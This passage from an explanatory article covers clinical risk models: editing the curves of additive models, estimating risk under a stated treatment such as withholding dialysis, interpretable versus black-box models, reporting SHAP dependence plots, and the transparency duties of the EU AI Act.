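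They also changed the age curve, which dropped sharply after 100. The drop might have reflected hardy survivors or just a small number of patients, so the team raised the curve to the level for slightly younger people. The edit affected 28 of 5,000 sampled patients, lowered accuracy by 0.0004, and wrongly moved two survivors into the high-risk group. The program also showed that the edit mainly affected women, since more women live to that age.

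For another model, trained on 26,564 children to predict treatment for sepsis, the physician flattened a dip in risk at temperatures of 103 to 104°F, concerned that a child in that range might miss treatment. At low blood pressures, the physician accepted more false alarms, partly because the curve there depended on very few children. Only 19 in a sample of 5,000 had a systolic pressure more than 20 mmHg below normal for their age. These edits make the curves safer to use, but the model still predicts which children doctors treated for sepsis rather than which children had it.

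In the creatinine case, a doctor could keep the curve level above 4 mg/dL, which gives a risk of 20% at 5 mg/dL, or raise the risk at that point to 30% or 40%. The fitted model doesn't show which figure is right. The advantage of editing is that this judgement is visible, whereas the finished model contains no sign of the decision when a developer quietly drops a variable. The program by Wang and colleagues keeps a history of every change with the editor's reasons, and anyone who disagrees with a change can reverse it.

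Some people find this too easy. One of the seven data scientists who tried the program thought it more objective to retrain a model until it learned the expected pattern, but retraining this way involves just as much judgement and usually leaves less of a record. Another warned that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". The data scientists also disagreed about a curve in a loan model that gave people with very little debt a worse score. Two raised the score even though they thought the pattern made sense, while another would not change it without asking a finance expert.

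### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

None of these repairs estimates what would happen to a patient without dialysis. Van Geloven and colleagues recommend that developers who want to inform a treatment decision define the risk being predicted by specifying which patients face the decision, when doctors make it, the outcome and its time frame, and the treatment option. For example, a model might predict the 30-day risk of death for intensive-care patients with severe kidney failure if doctors do not start dialysis.

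One way to estimate this risk is to give untreated patients extra weight so that they also represent similar treated patients. At 5 mg/dL in the invented example, 5% of patients go untreated, so each of them counts as 20. Out of 1,000 patients, 50 are untreated and 20 of those die. The estimated risk is 40%, which is correct, but with only 50 untreated patients the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 54%.

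The estimate depends on the assumption that the records contain everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If doctors withheld dialysis from patients who looked close to death, and did not record that impression, the estimate will be too high. If they gave dialysis to everyone above 5 mg/dL, there are no untreated patients above that level to estimate from. The team would also need to measure the reasons for treatment as they stood when the doctors decided, including any that the finished model does not use.

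A randomised trial avoids most of this because chance decides who gets the treatment. But trials are often small and exclude many ordinary patients, and some participants do not follow their assigned treatment. For most hospitals, a sensible compromise is to use the existing model only for forecasting and keep it out of decisions about dialysis until someone has estimated the risk relevant to those decisions.

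### An additive model from the start, or a black box with explanations?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should be made with models that people can understand directly, not black boxes explained afterwards. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong for some patients. Rudin also disputed that interpretable models have to be less accurate, at least for tabular data with meaningful variables.

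Clinical data mostly support Rudin's claim about accuracy. The additive models of Lengerich and colleagues predicted death as accurately as boosted trees and neural networks, and the additive model of high blood pressure in the Chilean survey came within 0.001 of the version with interactions. In the bladder cancer data, plain logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.713, against 0.723 for the constrained boosted trees, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A boosted model with five variables reached 0.727. InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine* documentation makes the more general claim that additive boosted models are often as accurate as the best black boxes. That claim comes from the software's developers, but these results are consistent with it.

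The developers of the kidney-injury model make the opposing case. They chose boosted trees because, in their view, they consistently outperform linear models and deep neural networks on hospital records, and because they handle interactions and missing values. The final model combines 61 variables, many of which describe how a measurement changed over time, and interactions could well matter in such data. But an additive model can also use boosted trees, fit curves and accept missing values, so the advantage of boosted trees over linear models is not a reason to reject an additive model.

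There are better reasons to keep a complex model. It may be clearly more accurate on the hospital's own patients, or it may have already passed tests in several hospitals that a replacement would have to repeat. An additive model with 61 correlated variables is not easy to read either, because the effect of one process is split across several curves. Additivity also does not stop a model from learning treatment effects. Additive models learned the asthma pattern and the creatinine peak as readily as other models did.

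An additive model's plot reliably shows the model's own curve, and a reviewer can correct the curve for one feature without changing the others. A hospital should therefore train both an additive model and a more complex one, and ask the developers of the complex model to show how much it gains. If the gain is negligible, the additive model is the better choice. Otherwise the hospital can keep the complex model, but reviewers will need individual curves or a prediction band alongside each dependence plot.

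### What to report

Readers of a paper or product file need to know which version of SHAP produced a plot, which background data it used, what scale the values are on, how many patients lie in each part of the range, and which checks the team carried out. An invented entry for creatinine could read:

"The plot shows marginal SHAP values in log-odds, calculated against 200 background patients drawn at random from all admissions in 2024. It covers 9,000 patients who were not in the training data, 410 of them above 5 mg/dL. We expected that risk would not fall as values rose above 1.2 mg/dL, but it fell above 4 mg/dL in 97 of 100 resamples and in a spline model. It did not fall among patients without dialysis. The predictions assume that dialysis is used as it is now, so they are not suitable for deciding who receives it."

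Few papers include anything like the last three sentences. Abbas and colleagues point out that their faulty model did well on the measures researchers usually report under TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for papers on prediction models. They want a test of direction to become routine and estimate that it takes an afternoon. Van Geloven and colleagues suggest extending the guideline to require developers to state which treatment their predictions assume.

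European law will soon require some of this information for products. Under Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, suppliers of high-risk systems must make them transparent enough for a hospital to understand the output and use it properly, and must include the information needed to do so in the instructions. According to Günther and colleagues, these duties apply to stand-alone systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses from 2 December 2027, and to systems built into products that other EU safety laws already cover from 2 August 2028. Many clinical risk models count as medical devices and would probably fall under the later date.

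The article does not require SHAP or any other particular method. European standards bodies are still writing the technical standards that suppliers could follow to show compliance, so it is not yet clear how much suppliers will have to say about dependence plots.
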